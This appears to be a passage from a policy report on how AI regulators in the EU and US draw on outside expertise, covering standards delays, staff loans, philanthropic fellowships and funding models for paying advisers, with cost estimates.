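CEN and CENELEC were due to send the Commission a final report by 30 April 2025, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025). The Commission later revised its deadline, and drafting continued into 2026. An argument over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited, held up work on quality management for more than a year. Large American companies wanted to reuse the standard, but other members thought it didn't fit the Act.

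Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected the big companies of delaying on purpose, but the disagreement was real. The Commission itself said that the international standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Whatever the motive, the Commission had little power to speed things up. It can set deadlines for its own staff, but it mostly has to wait when volunteers miss theirs.

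### People on loan to the US government

In the United States, outside employers and funders also pay for people who work alongside officials. NIST's December 2025 notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, invited experts to apply for jobs at the US testing centre, come as guest researchers, or collaborate through non-profits. The work included attacking AI agents to find weaknesses and testing what models can do in biology.

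A guest researcher's home employer usually keeps paying her salary. Members of the centre's consortium likewise lend their staff's time. Lending one engineer makes little difference to a large AI company, but a laboratory of six would lose a sixth of its staff.

Staff loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act last up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, and the two sides agree who pays. Federal agencies can also lend each other staff without charge. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so borrowing ten would save the centre up to $3.5 million a year, almost a quarter of its 2026 funding.

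Borrowed staff save a regulator money only until they leave. Von Knebel warns that outside help can make a regulator more dependent over time if its own staff don't learn from it. A centre that borrows ten testers should therefore pair each of them with an employee who will still be there in three years.

American law makes it simpler for agencies to accept free labour than subsidised labour. A criminal statute bars outsiders from topping up an executive-branch employee's salary for government work, but it exempts special government employees and people who serve without pay. A foundation that wants to help an agency hire a researcher therefore can't just add $200,000 to her federal salary, but it can support her while she works there without pay.

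#### Philanthropic fellowships

Foundations also pay for fellows to spend a year or two in a congressional office or federal agency. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded largely by the foundation Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI fellows in both. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Critics said the fellows brought the funder's priorities with them. They argued that the programme drew Washington's attention to catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that it helped make the case for licensing rules that could benefit the leading companies. Horizon says that its funders don't choose the fellows or direct their work, and that the fellows answer to their host offices.

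That is a good answer to the charge that fellows take orders, but a weaker one to the charge that money decides which subjects get fellows at all. A short-staffed senator's office will probably accept a free expert on AI risk, but may never be offered one on AI and employment law. Still, an office without a fellow may have to get its technical advice from lobbyists. Comparing the bills and hearings of offices with and without fellows would help show how much difference the fellows make.

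### What it would cost to pay

The cheapest remedy is to pay the day rate for all the work. The table applies €450 a day to work that is unpaid now or was in the past. The day counts are assumptions because neither the panel nor the chairs have published timesheets.

| Work | Days | Cost at €450 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Three panel members spend a month each on their own alert | 60–66 | €27,000–29,700 |
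| All 60 panel members spend ten days a year on meetings and reading | 600 | €270,000 |
| The code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs work two days a week for 40 weeks | 1,040 | €468,000 |

The costs in the table add up to less than 2% of the AI Office's 2025 budget, so cost is a poor reason to leave this work unpaid.

A more serious objection is that paid advisers may become reluctant to annoy the office that pays them. But at ten days a year, each adviser would earn €4,500, and few professors would change their advice to keep that. Paying for alerts is harder, since a day rate could reward people for pursuing weak ones. The panel's chair could approve a limited number of days for each alert without asking the AI Office. A day rate also does little for a charity that can't spare its only AI specialist, unless the fee goes to the charity so that it can hire cover.

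#### Paid leave from universities

A university could release a professor from some of her teaching while she advises a regulator. If the university pays for this, rich universities will supply most of the advisers. If the regulator pays, a fifth of one person's time would cost about $70,000 a year, based on IFP's figure for a technical employee, though most professors would cost less.

The main objection to the leave is that it would help people who already have secure jobs and do nothing for doctoral students, freelancers and campaigners. A university may also rely on company money, a risk that ICCL raised with the Commission, so the regulator should ask who funds the leave.

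#### Pooled funding

Several funders could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose who receives the money. Canada's energy regulator already pays outsiders to take part in its hearings, and the EU does something similar on a small scale by supporting four groups in standard-setting. Funding one full-time specialist at each of 20 civil society organisations would cost about €1.2 million a year before overheads, based on the AI Office's pay for someone with ten years' experience.

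A government that chooses which outside experts to fund could favour its gentler critics. Publishing the selection criteria and the rejected applications would make this favouritism harder to hide.

Companies could also pay into the fund, but then the regulator's critics would depend partly on the companies it regulates. Von Knebel points to the FDA, which gets much of its money for drug reviews from company fees. As this dependence grew, approvals became faster and more drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Other things changed over the same period, so the fees may not be the cause. A compulsory levy would be safer than gifts, because a company could not withhold it after an unwelcome report.

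#### A foundation attached to the agency

IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a non-profit foundation for NIST, the US testing centre's parent body. Companies, philanthropies and others could donate to the foundation, which could run large fellowship programmes and partnerships that an agency can't easily run itself. Members of Congress have introduced the bill in two successive Congresses. IFP doesn't estimate how much the foundation would raise, and says the centre would still need public money for its core work.

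A company that donated to the foundation would help pay the people who test its models, and it could give less the year after a bad result. To reduce this risk, the foundation could pool all gifts, bar donors from choosing fellows or topics, and publish every donation. It could also refuse money from AI developers, as METR does. It would then rely more on philanthropists, and its fellows would face the same questions as Horizon's about who decided what they should work on.
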